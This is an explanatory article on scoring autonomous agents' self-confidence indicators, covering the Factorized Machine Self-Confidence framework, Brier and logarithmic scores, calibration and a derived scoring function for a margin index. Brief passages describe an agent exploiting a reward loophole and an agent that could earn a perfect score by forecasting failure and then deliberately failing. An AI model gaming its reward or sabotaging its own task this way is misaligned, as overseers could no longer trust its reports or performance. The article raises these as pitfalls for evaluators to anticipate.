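# Scoring an agent's confidence in its own parts: proper scoring rules, other accuracy measures and the ground truth they need

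## What is a self-confidence indicator, and when is it valid?

A self-confidence indicator is a number that an autonomous system reports to show how far it expects itself, or one of its parts, to meet a stated standard. A delivery robot might report one before it sets out, and a software agent might attach one to finished work. Engineers want these numbers because people now assign tasks to systems whose workings they do not know and whose failures do not resemble human ones. Someone who watches a colleague do one job well can usually guess what else the colleague can do, but such guesses are less reliable for machines. A system that could accurately report in advance which jobs exceed its limits would therefore help whoever assigns them.

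Hutchins and colleagues coined the phrase "machine self-confidence" in 2015 for indicator values that human designers set by hand. Sweet and colleagues developed a way to compute it the following year. *Machine Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-Analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) defines self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its goals after accounting for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution. The paper divides self-confidence into five factors, taken from the group's earlier work, and shows how to compute one of them. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this framework, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence.

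### The delivery truck

The running example is an autonomous truck that carries doughnuts through a road network. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. Roadside sensors give some information about the gang's location. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left or right, go back, or stay still. Some routes let the truck locate the gang before heading for the goal, but they take longer, while quicker routes carry a greater risk of capture. A human dispatcher, who has no detailed knowledge of the software, decides whether the run should go ahead.

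The agent, in this vocabulary, is the software: the algorithms, models and data that make the decisions. The truck's hardware, the roads and the weather belong to the context in which the agent operates. Researchers commonly describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which has four ingredients:

(S, A, T, R), where T gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ from state s after action a.

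S is the set of states, here the possible positions of the truck and the gang, and A is the set of actions. T is the agent's model of how the world moves, which includes the habits of the gang. R, the reward, attaches a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on how the truck got there. (If the sensors leave the gang's position uncertain, the problem becomes a harder, partially observable one. Israelsen and colleagues mostly keep to the simpler version.)

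A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a solver is an algorithm that looks for a policy with a high expected total reward. One solver, value iteration, finds the best policy by working through every combination of state and action until its estimates settle. That takes too long on a large road network, so the truck uses Monte Carlo tree search. This solver simulates a limited number of possible futures from the current position, each to a limited depth, and picks the action with the best simulated results. More simulations generally give a better policy. The agent nearly always follows an approximation of the best policy, and the quality of that approximation may vary between networks.

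The rewards are easy to mistake for a measure of success. In the doughnut version, the agent loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 on reaching the goal. The 2019 paper used an earlier version of the problem, in which a ground vehicle leads a convoy with a VIP away from a pursuer. There the agent lost only one point per step, but still lost 1,000 for capture and gained 1,000 for escape. Capture was thus as bad as a thousand steps of delay in the older version and as bad as ten in the newer one, so it makes sense for an agent with the older rewards to hide far longer. Israelsen and colleagues call their numbers arbitrary, and they describe rewards in general as tuning knobs that designers adjust until the behaviour looks satisfactory.

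### The competency standard and the five indicators

For this reason the framework has an evaluator set a competency standard, rather than relying on the agent's own reward to decide whether it is competent. The standard is the level of performance against which the agent then computes an indicator. It might be a maximum delivery time, a minimum total reward, or an acceptable fraction of damaged doughnuts. The evaluator may be the dispatcher, the owner of the bakery, or a city official who cares mainly about police tickets. A designer could multiply all the rewards by ten without changing any turn the truck makes, so a total reward doesn't show whether the agent is competent until somebody decides what total is good enough. An expected total also hides the spread of results, including the rare disasters that a dispatcher may care about most.

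Whether a run counts as a success depends on the standard chosen. In one set of simulations, Israelsen and colleagues counted a delivery as successful if the total reward was zero or more. A truck earned 2,000 points for arriving and lost 200 per step, so one that arrived intact after eleven steps would have failed, though a more patient evaluator could call the same run a success.

The framework has five indicators, each tied to a different part of the agent.

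| Indicator | Part of the agent | Question | What the competency standard fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (I_O) | The policy, as carried out on the task | Will the results be good enough? | The acceptable range of results |
| Solver (I_S) | The planning algorithm | Does it find good enough actions, given the agent's model? | A minimum quality of solution |
| Model (I_M) | The model of the world | Does the model match reality well enough? | The required fit between predictions and observations |
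| Intent (I_A) | The translation of a user's wishes into a task | Did the agent encode the wishes correctly? | Sufficient agreement with the user's preferences |
| Experience (I_H) | The record of past tasks | What do earlier attempts at this or similar tasks imply? | How far past experience should count |

The outcome indicator concerns what the agent can achieve, while the other four, the subsystem indicators, mostly concern how it achieves it. The 2019 paper uses an analogy to distinguish the outcome indicator from the solver indicator. A very able athlete may know that the score has put the game out of reach, which corresponds to a high solver indicator and a low outcome indicator. A poor athlete may be too naive to read the state of the game, in which case the assessment of the outcome should not be trusted at all.

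Israelsen and colleagues vary the delivery problem in several ways to show how the indicators should change. If the dispatcher requires the truck to pass through an extra location first, the outcome indicator should fall as that location gets further from the goal. If the agent's preferences match the dispatcher's exactly but it has never done the task before, the intent indicator should be high and the experience indicator low. A finer-grained model of space and time should raise the model indicator, but it also makes the planning problem larger, so the solver indicator may drop unless the solver gets more computing time.

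These dependencies mostly run one way. The outcome indicator is trustworthy only when the solver indicator is high, but the solver indicator does not depend on the outcome indicator. In one simulation, the solver did not have enough time to settle on a good policy, and every simulated run ended with a negative total. The outcome indicator was therefore at its minimum, which was a correct forecast. But a dispatcher who saw only that number could not tell whether the road network was hopeless or the solver needed more time. The remedy would be to cancel the run in the first case and to let the solver run longer in the second.

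The outcome indicator in its main form runs from −1 to 1 and reflects the margin by which results exceed or miss the standard. Like the other indicators, it is not a probability of success. An agent might be nearly certain to succeed, but only by a small margin, and a cautious engineer would not call that a confident design. The framework is also less complete than it appears in the table, because Israelsen and colleagues give detailed computations only for the outcome and solver indicators. They discuss possible approaches for the other three, and they do not claim that five is the right number.

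### Perceived and actual competence

An agent with a high self-confidence indicator may still be incompetent, because the agent computes the indicator itself and can get it wrong. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual competence and compare the gap to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in a field to overestimate how well they do.

An agent can perform well but forecast its own performance badly, or the reverse. Suppose one truck completes nine runs in ten but forecasts only a 50 per cent chance of success, while another completes one run in ten and forecasts 10 per cent. The first truck is much more competent, but the second has the valid indicator because its forecast matches its record. A dispatcher could safely use that forecast to decide whether to send the truck out. Roughly, an indicator is valid when the competence it attributes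 to the agent agrees with the competence observed under the same competency standard.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of the harm an invalid indicator can do. A software team uses an agent to look for bugs in proposed code changes, and automatically blocks any change in which the agent reports a bug with more than 85 per cent confidence. After a month, the team finds that reports made at 90 per cent confidence were right only 55 per cent of the time. By then the rule has held up dozens of legitimate changes. The agent may well have been useful for finding bugs, but the confidence figures attached to its reports misled the team.

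There is some evidence that the framework's indicators help people. Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 participants, recruited online, decided whether to authorize or cancel simulated doughnut runs. Participants earned money for approved runs that succeeded, lost a lot when the gang caught the truck and lost a little for each cancellation. Those who saw both the outcome and the solver reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. A later study, which also compared the framework's reports with randomly generated ones, had similar findings, so people were probably not just responding to the presence of a report. But an indicator can be useful in this way without being valid. A dispatcher can benefit from one that is always much too optimistic if it is higher for the easy runs than for the hard ones.

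### What a validation would have to measure

The US Department of Defense's advanced research agency, DARPA, tried to define more exactly what it means for such reports to be right through a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. One motive it gave was that autonomous systems could not tell their human partners when a change in weather or lighting had altered the systems' competence (DARPA, 2019). DARPA asked its contractors to specify metrics for the self-assessments, and Israelsen and colleagues list four.

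Coverage is whether the self-assessment captures everything that influences competence, including, for the truck, rain on the roadside sensors. Correctness is whether the agent correctly estimates the effect of each influence, for instance how many sightings of the gang are lost when it rains. Fidelity is whether the predicted level of competence is accurate. If the agent forecasts success on 60 per cent of wet runs, about 60 per cent of them should succeed. Reliability is whether the agent then keeps to the level it stated.

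Scoring rules, which grade forecasts against results, address fidelity directly and the other three only indirectly. An agent that doesn't account for rain could forecast the right average over wet and dry days, and its forecasts would look accurate unless someone scored wet and dry days separately. A truck whose performance declined steadily would also score well if its forecasts declined at the same rate, even though it had not maintained the performance it first forecast.

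The metrics can also be interpreted loosely in practice. In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) of BAE Systems, one of the contractors, measured three of the four for a neural network that judged the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. They defined reliability and gave an example but reported no result. Coverage was above 95 per cent. For correctness, they counted how often their system predicted which "strategy" (a group of similar activation patterns inside the network) the network would use, which is much narrower than knowing the effect of each influence on competence. The figure was 90 per cent for a single predicted strategy and 100 per cent for a predicted distribution over strategies.

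Planer and Sierchio based their fidelity figures on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Fidelity was 80 per cent when the system summarized its performance over a few combinations of conditions, and 99 per cent when it could assess each measurement using the full detail of the conditions it had learned. This gain fits the idea that a forecast should depend on the circumstances of the particular case. However, a perfect Brier score is zero, while higher fidelity is better, and Planer and Sierchio do not state how they converted one into the other, so another contractor's 99 per cent may not mean the same thing.

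### Why the built-in safeguards fall short

Two features of the framework offer some protection against unwarranted confidence. First, the outcome indicator depends on the solver indicator, and both depend on the model indicator, so a low value for one indicator is a reason to doubt a high value for any that depend on it. Second, the competency standard comes from outside the agent, so the agent can't appear more competent by lowering it.

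Israelsen and colleagues consider this protection limited, because the data behind the indicators still come largely from the agent's own model of the task. In an extension of one of their hypothetical cases, high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing the truck and wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. The agent's model contains no ambushes, so its simulated runs go well and the outcome indicator is high. The solver indicator is also high, because the solver performs well on the problem as modelled. A model indicator might expose the error, but its statistical form requires a log of real runs, and none exists before the first delivery in a new network. The outside standard doesn't help either, because it sets how good the results must be, and the agent is wrong about what the results will be.

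They also worry that an agent can meet a standard stated only in terms of reward without improving its deliveries. If the agent's reward function happens to favour the standard, a policy that exploits a loophole in the reward will also produce a high indicator.

The remaining option is to compare the reports with something the agent did not supply. Israelsen and colleagues ask for objective measures of how well an agent forecasts and how it performs afterwards. Such measures exist for outcome indicators. In 2022 and 2023, members of the group used the Brier score to grade versions of the outcome indicator against actual or simulated performance. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) reported that their method can capture changes in an aircraft's ability to achieve the outcomes critical to its mission.

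The ground truth for an outcome forecast is the observed result, whether the truck arrives in time. No such event shows whether the solver's plan was good, because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed, for example if the gang's motorcycles break down. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the Brier score could be adapted to the solver and model indicators if appropriate ground truth is available, but they do not specify what that ground truth would be. They call the use of other scoring rules and accuracy measures, for these and the remaining indicators, an important open area of work.

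## How does a proper scoring rule test a forecast of success?

Suppose a dispatcher allows one hour for a delivery, and the agent forecasts a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time. One late arrival cannot refute the forecast, because even if the forecast is right, the truck will be late three times in ten on average. A test needs many forecasts and a way to grade each one so that accurate forecasts earn the best average grade.

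A scoring rule is a function that turns a forecast and an observed outcome into a number. Lower is better by the convention of scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package for evaluating forecasts. Write S(F, y) for the score of forecast F when the outcome is y, and let G be the true probability distribution of the outcome Y. The rule is proper if

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every forecast F,

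where E is the average over outcomes drawn from G. In words, no forecast has a better expected score than the true one. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. (A rule that awarded 1 to everything would be proper and useless.) No agent knows G, but the same inequality applies to beliefs: an agent that believes G should expect its best score from reporting G.

Lindgren (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that a proper score does not reward cheating. This matters even for a planning algorithm, which has no motive to cheat, because engineers compare versions of an agent and keep the one with the best average score, or train a network directly to lower the score. With an improper rule, either procedure can favour a version whose reports differ from what its own calculations imply.

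### Squared error and absolute error

The Brier score for one run is (f − y)², where f is the reported probability of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let p be the probability that the agent actually believes. A success then costs (1 − f)² and a failure costs f², so the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term (f − p)² is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gives the lowest expected score, and the Brier score is strictly proper. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9, and 0.30 if it reports certain success.

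Lindgren derives that, for any numerical quantity, the expected squared error is the quantity's variance plus the squared gap between the forecast mean and the true mean. Squared error is therefore proper, but in general not strictly proper, because many distributions share a mean. For a yes/no event, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The absolute error, |f − y|, looks like a milder version of the same idea, but it is improper. Its expected value is

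p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p),

which is a straight line in f. When p is above one half the line slopes downwards, so the best report is 1, and when p is below one half the best report is 0. An agent that believes 0.7 expects an error of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 and only 0.30 if it claims to be certain. The reason is that absolute error suits forecasts of a median, and the median result of a run with a 70 per cent chance of success is simply "success". An engineer who tuned an agent by average absolute error would end up with one that was sure of everything.

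### The logarithmic score

The other common rule for yes/no events is the logarithmic score, which is −log f after a success and −log(1 − f) after a failure. It is also strictly proper. The slope of its expected value with respect to f is (f − p)/(f(1 − f)), which is negative when f is below p and positive when f is above p, so the expected score has its only minimum at f = p.

The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. The table gives the penalty when a run fails, using natural logarithms.

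| Forecast of success | Brier score after a failure | Logarithmic score after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

When an attempt fails, raising the forecast of success from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the Brier penalty by less than a quarter but triples the logarithmic penalty. A single failure after a forecast of certain success makes the average logarithmic penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

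Two proper rules can therefore rank the same agents differently. Suppose 99 of 100 deliveries succeed, and one agent always forecasts 0.9999 while another always forecasts 0.95. The first has the better Brier score, 0.0100 against 0.0115, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.092 against 0.081. Given the true rate of 0.99, the first agent is far too sure and the second is too cautious, and strict propriety does not determine which error is worse.

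A result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which scoringrules sets out, helps with the choice. Suppose a dispatcher sends the truck only when the forecast exceeds a threshold c. The dispatcher receives a penalty of c for each truck that goes out and fails, and 1 − c for each truck that stays in when it would have succeeded. These penalties make c the right threshold. Every proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5.

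The logarithmic score thus suits a dispatcher who acts only on near-certainty, perhaps because the cargo is medicine and losing it would be a disaster. The Brier score is a reasonable choice for doughnuts, where a lost load may cost little more than a missed sale. It also limits the penalty for any single run, so one bad forecast can't ruin the average.

### Calibration, resolution and the base rate

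An average Brier score doesn't show what is wrong with an agent's forecasts. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard method for splitting the score into parts.

An agent makes 100 deliveries. It forecasts a 0.8 chance of success for 50 of them, of which 35 succeed, and 0.4 for the other 50, of which 15 succeed. At 0.8, each success has a squared error of 0.04 and each failure 0.64. At 0.4, each success has a squared error of 0.36 and each failure 0.16. The squared errors add up to 22, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.22.

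Now take any group of runs that share a forecast f, and let o be the fraction that succeed. By the same algebra as in the proof above, the average score within the group is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). If b is the success rate over all the runs, the average of o(1 − o) across them equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)². Putting these together gives

Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b).

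The first term is miscalibration. The agent forecast success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 for the two groups, and the actual rates were 0.7 and 0.3. Both forecasts were 0.1 too high, so the term is 0.1² = 0.01. The second term, resolution, lowers the score. The actual rates each differ from the overall rate of 0.5 by 0.2, so this term is 0.2² = 0.04. The last term, uncertainty, is 0.25 and depends only on the base rate, not on the forecasts. The score is therefore 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

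Subtracting 0.1 from every forecast would remove the miscalibration but improve the score only to 0.21. A large improvement would require better resolution, for example from a sensor that helped the agent tell which runs would meet the gang.

An agent that forecast 0.5 for all 100 deliveries would be perfectly calibrated, because half of them succeeded. But its forecasts would not help a dispatcher decide which runs to cancel. Their resolution is zero and their Brier score is 0.25. Lindgren describes the goal of forecasting as minimizing uncertainty subject to calibration, and the constant forecast is calibrated but does nothing to reduce uncertainty.

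*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes a similar point with two hypothetical code-review agents. One gives every submission 70 per cent confidence. The other gives correct submissions 95 per cent and incorrect ones 30 per cent. If 70 per cent of the submissions are correct, the first agent is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, while the second scores about 0.03. The paper credits the second with both good calibration and good discrimination. As described, though, the submissions it gives 95 per cent are always correct and those it gives 30 per cent never are, so it is worse calibrated than the first. Its Brier score is lower, and therefore better, because its resolution is so much higher. The paper's claim that the Brier score rewards only agents with both good calibration and good discrimination is therefore a little too strong.

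Some evaluators report discrimination separately as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. For the 100 deliveries it is 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it would still be 0.70 if the agent halved every forecast, but a dispatcher who took the halved forecasts at face value would cancel far too many runs.

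The base-rate term also makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between tasks. On an easy road network where 95 per cent of runs succeed, an agent that always forecasts 0.95 scores 0.0475 without distinguishing any run from any other. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for programs that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, corrects for this with a rescaling by the statistician Robert Winkler. A perfect predictor gets 1, a predictor that always forecasts the model's average success rate gets 0, and anything worse gets a negative score. The simplest rescaling of this kind divides the forecaster's Brier score by the score for always forecasting the average, then subtracts the result from one. For the 100 deliveries, this gives 1 − 0.22/0.25, or 0.12.

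The agent's modest advantage over a constant forecast of 0.5 may be luck. Lindgren recommends comparing two forecasters by the difference in their scores on each observation, because both face the same outcome. Here that difference averages 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.02, which is weak evidence of a real advantage. The advantage would reach two standard errors after nearly 200 deliveries with the same pattern. A robot that makes a few deliveries a week would need a long time to collect that many, which is one reason researchers usually score outcome forecasts in simulation.

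### From simulated runs to a probability

This test assumes that the agent reports a probability, but the framework's outcome indicator is not one. To get a probability, the evaluator states the standard as a condition that a run either meets or fails. The agent uses its own model of the world to simulate its policy many times from the known starting conditions, and counts the runs that meet the condition. If k of n runs meet it, the odds of success are w = k/(n − k), and the probability is w/(1 + w), which equals k/n.

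With 80 good runs in 100, the odds w are 4 and the probability w/(1 + w) is 4/5, or 0.8. Calculating the odds first doesn't change the answer, since w/(1 + w) always equals k/n, the fraction of good runs. Israelsen and colleagues call these odds the Omega ratio. In finance, "Omega ratio" usually means the ratio of average gains above a threshold to average losses below it.

The odds matter because the framework builds its outcome indicators from ratios of good results to bad ones, then converts them to a scale from −1 to 1. Odds of w become 2w/(1 + w) − 1, which is 0.6 in the example. A dispatcher who read that as a 60 per cent chance would be 20 percentage points too low. Adding one and halving recovers the probability of 0.8, but only if every simulated run counts equally. The indicator's main form takes margins into account, so it needs a different kind of scoring.

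An evaluator also has to keep the numerical value. Conlon and colleagues expect operators to see a verbal label instead, and "very good" covers every value above 0.5. If all runs counted equally, that would include any probability of success from 75 to 100 per cent.

A forecast can do well on the Brier score with fairly few simulated runs. Even if the agent's model is perfect, the fraction k/n varies by chance around the true p, which adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected score. With 25 runs, the expected score is only 4 per cent above the best attainable. Chance variation can do much more harm under the logarithmic score. If all 25 simulated runs succeed, the forecast is 1, and a single real failure then brings an infinite penalty. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 89 per cent would get 25 successes in 25 runs about one time in twenty. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and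 one imaginary failure to the count, which turns 25 out of 25 into 26 out of 27, or 0.96.

### The published scores

*Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) reports one of the tests by the group behind the framework. The group trained a neural network as the agent's world model. The network was a recurrent variational autoencoder, which has a memory of earlier steps and draws random values to generate a different plausible future each time. The method starts from one observation of the true initial state and simulates the whole run, with the agent's planner choosing the actions. It repeats this to get a distribution of outcomes. The same simulated runs can be used to estimate the chances of several outcomes. In one example, they gave 83 per cent confidence that a ball would reach its target within 15 seconds and a 4 per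 cent chance that it would exceed a certain speed.

One task was CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright for the whole episode. The other was Pusher, in which a two-jointed arm has to push a ball to a target and keep its speed low. The researchers ran both tasks with and without random noise in the actions, and added a version of Pusher in which the arm's strength varied and was hidden from the model. They scored 1,000 forecasts for each task against what happened in the original simulated environment.

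One baseline was a probabilistic network without memory, which predicts a bell-shaped distribution for the next state, one step at a time. The other was a deterministic network, which predicts a single future. It can only forecast a probability of 0 or 1, so its Brier score is the share of runs it predicted wrongly.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to separate randomness in the world from ignorance due to a shortage of training data. They trained several networks whose disagreement reflects the shortage, and then trained a generative network on the remaining errors. They tested this on a noisy Pusher task and on a simulated drone carrying a hidden payload of varying mass. Success meant that the ball in Pusher, or the drone itself in the other task, reached a target location within a set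 time. Each task had 250 scenarios. The baselines were the network without memory and a generative network of the 2022 type.

| Study and task | Condition | New model | Network without memory | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues, 2022: CartPole | No noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole | Noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher | No noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
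| Pusher | Noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher | Hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |
| Acharya and colleagues, 2023: Pusher | More data | 0.072 | 0.416 | 0.391 |
| Pusher | A tenth of the data | 0.061 | 0.539 | 0.439 |
| Drone | More data | 0.190 | 0.712 | 0.272 |
| Drone | Less data | 0.245 | 0.782 | 0.327 |

The new model has the lowest score in every row. In a calibration curve for the 2022 Pusher task, the generative model's probabilities were also the closest to the observed frequencies, though they did not match them perfectly. The probabilities from the network without memory clustered near 0 and 1.

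However, some of the baselines are very easy to beat. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 on any task, and every baseline in the 2023 study did worse than that. The baseline score of 0.782 for the drone is possible only if the forecasts fell on the wrong side of 0.5 in more than two thirds of the scenarios. Reversing each forecast, so that 0.9 became 0.1, would have given a score of 0.22 or better, which beats the new model's 0.245. With less data, the new model hardly improved on the constant forecast.

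Neither paper gives the success rates, so we can't tell how much resolution the models had. If the arm in the 2022 Pusher task succeeded nine times in ten, a constant forecast of 0.9 would have scored 0.09, about the same as the new model's average of 0.088. If it succeeded half the time, 0.088 would be impressive. The base rates may have varied, because the new model did better with the hidden arm strength than without it, and a hidden handicap should make forecasting harder unless it also makes the results more one-sided. The papers also report no margins of error, and with 250 scenarios, the slight improvement on Pusher after a tenfold cut in training data could well be due to chance.

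The scores also don't transfer from one study to the other, because a Brier score applies only to a particular combination of model, task, standard of success and starting conditions. A network of the 2022 type was the best model on every version of Pusher in the 2022 paper, with scores between 0.060 and 0.119. As a baseline on the 2023 version, which defined success differently, it scored 0.391 and 0.439.

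Related work applies outcome indicators to reconnaissance drones. *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) introduced an indicator based on concrete results instead of total reward, because an operator can more easily say how many targets a drone should visit than how many points it should earn. In the 2025 extension, Conlon and colleagues simulated 25 one-minute missions in calm air and 25 in strong wind, and derived indicators for the remaining battery charge, the time to the first target and the number of targets visited out of six. In calm air the drone nearly always visited three targets, and the indicator for "three or more" was at its maximum. In strong wind it visited 2.5 targets on average, with a much wider spread, and the same indicator dropped to roughly even.

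This response to the wind does not show that the indicators are accurate. Each indicator was calculated from 25 missions, there were no other missions to check it against, and the paper reports no Brier score. A second batch from the same simulator would test only whether 25 missions were enough. Testing the forecasts themselves would require comparing them with flights from another source.

### Accurate forecasts from bad agents

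A good score is no evidence that the agent performs well. A truck that completes one run in ten and always forecasts a 10 per cent chance of success has a Brier score of 0.09. A truck that completes nine in ten and always forecasts 90 per cent gets the same score, because the rule treats success and failure symmetrically. Their logarithmic scores are also equal.

The proof that a scoring rule is proper takes the probability of success as given. That is reasonable for a weather forecaster, who cannot affect the weather, but an agent that acts can change its own chances. If a truck has a 60 per cent chance of arriving when it drives as well as it can, its expected Brier score is 0.24 even with honest forecasts. It can get a perfect score of zero every time by forecasting certain failure and then deliberately stopping before it arrives.

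This does no harm when an evaluator scores an agent whose policy is already fixed. It would matter if engineers used the score to train the policy as well as the forecasts, because a policy that reliably fails would score better than one that usually succeeds. Acharya and colleagues avoid the problem by training the world model on random actions, without reference to any task, and using a separate planner to pursue the reward.

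## Which scoring rules fit reports that are not a single probability?

An evaluator can score a report only if results can contradict it, at least on average. The report may be a probability, a whole distribution, or a defined quantity such as the median arrival time. An evaluator can't score "Confidence: 0.67" until someone specifies what the 0.67 measures.

For an index that fails it, the evaluator can either score the forecast from which the agent computed the index, such as a set of simulated runs, or map the index to a probability. If 52 per cent of past runs with an index near 0.67 succeeded, the evaluator can read 0.67 as a 52 per cent chance and score that. The scored runs must be different from those used to build the map, because any map fits its own data too well. The score also depends on both the index and the map, so a good score doesn't show that the index was accurate before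 the conversion.

### Reports of a single quantity

Suppose an agent reports that a delivery will take 50 minutes. That could be the mean, the median, or the 90th percentile of its forecast, and the penalty for a delivery that takes 65 minutes depends on which one it is.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, uses a simulated asset price to show how much the ranking of forecasters depends on the error measure. Three forecasters predict the price 100,000 times. A statistician knows the process behind the prices and always forecasts the true mean. An optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. By squared error the statistician does best, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. By absolute error the pessimist comes narrowly first. By absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the actual price, the pessimist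 beats the statistician by a factor of 18. Dividing by the forecast instead puts the optimist first.

Absolute error rewards reporting the median, and the median price in this simulation was less than half the mean, so the statistician lost points for reporting the mean. The two percentage errors reward reporting quantities that hardly anybody wants to know. The first favours severe underestimates, so a delivery agent tuned to it would promise unrealistically short times. Yet in three of the four business surveys Gneiting cites, between 44 and 52 per cent of respondents used it.

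His remedy is for the evaluator either to announce the scoring function in advance or to name the quantity and pick a function that is consistent for it. Write S(x, y) for the score of report x when the result is y. The function is consistent for a quantity T if, whenever Y has distribution G,

E S(T(G), Y) ≤ E S(x, Y) for every report x.

A scoring function is consistent for a quantity if no report has a better expected score than the quantity's true value. It is strictly consistent if every other report has a worse expected score. A consistent scoring function is the counterpart of a proper scoring rule for reports that are a single number. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

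### Scoring the margin index

The main form of the framework's outcome indicator is a defined quantity, but it is easy to mistake for a probability. Let z be the result of a run and z* the standard. UPM, the upper partial moment, is the average gain above the standard, with runs that miss it counting as zero. LPM, the lower partial moment, is the average shortfall, with runs that meet the standard counting as zero. In its simplest version the index is

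I = (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM).

In one test case from Israelsen and colleagues, the result is −5 or 25 with equal probability, and the standard is zero. UPM is then 12.5 and LPM is 2.5, so I equals 2/3 even though the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed.

An evaluator who wanted a Brier score might add one to the index and halve the sum. That gives a "probability" of 0.83, with an expected Brier score of 0.361. Reporting the true probability of 0.5 would have given an expected score of 0.25, which is better. The agent knew the distribution of its results exactly, so the worse score comes entirely from the conversion.

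No formula can convert the index alone into a probability of success, because two trucks with the same index can have very different chances of succeeding. Suppose one truck gains 10 points in nine runs out of ten and loses 45 in the tenth, while another gains 90 points in one run out of ten and loses 5 in each of the others. UPM is 9 and LPM is 4.5 for both trucks, so both report an index of 1/3, although the first has a 90 per cent chance of success and the second has a 10 per cent chance. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. A map from index to probability built from past runs therefore holds only while the mix of large and small margins stays the same.

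However, the index can be scored directly. UPM minus LPM is the average of z − z*, and UPM plus LPM is the average of its absolute value, so

I = E[z − z*] / E|z − z*|.

Gneiting proves that a ratio of two expectations has a strictly consistent scoring function, and gives a general formula. Put these two expectations into the formula, choose x² for the convex function that it leaves open, and drop the terms that do not depend on the report. The result, up to a further term in z alone, is

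S(x, z) = |z − z*| (x − sign(z − z*))²,

where the sign is 1 above the standard and −1 below it. This application to the index is a derivation made here from Gneiting's theorem, not a result that he or Israelsen and colleagues state. It takes one line to check. Writing d for the margin z − z*, the expected score is

x² E|d| − 2x E[d] + E|d| = E|d| (x − I)² + E|d| (1 − I²).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when x equals I. In the example, the expected score is 8.33 for an agent that reports 2/3 and 15 for one that reports 0.

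Gneiting's theorem requires the quantity in the denominator to be positive for every result, but |z − z*| is zero when a run lands exactly on the standard. Such a run adds nothing to either expectation or to the score, so the argument fails only if every run lands there, and the index is then 0/0, which is undefined. The theorem also draws reports and results from the same range of numbers, whereas the index lies between −1 and 1 and a result can take any value. The one-line check does not need them to match, and *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) sets out consistent scoring for reports and observations of different kinds.

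If x is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the scoring function is four times the run's ordinary Brier score, multiplied by the run's margin. The 0.83 in the example is therefore the probability of success when each run is weighted by the size of its margin.

Gneiting has a general theorem showing that weights of this kind, which depend on the result, change the quantity under test. This is a problem when scoring ordinary probabilities. Suppose an evaluator considers failures especially serious and multiplies the Brier score of each failed run by ten. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.7 would then get its best expected score by reporting 0.19. The margin index is unusual because the changed quantity is the one the agent reports.

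The same approach covers variants of the index. Israelsen and colleagues allow a parameter k that makes the index steeper where gains and shortfalls nearly balance. Each value of the steeper index corresponds to exactly one value of the simple index, so the evaluator can convert it back before scoring. If the agent squares the margins before averaging them, the weight in the scoring function becomes the squared margin. If the agent counts every run equally, the weight becomes one, and the function is four times the Brier score for a probability of success.

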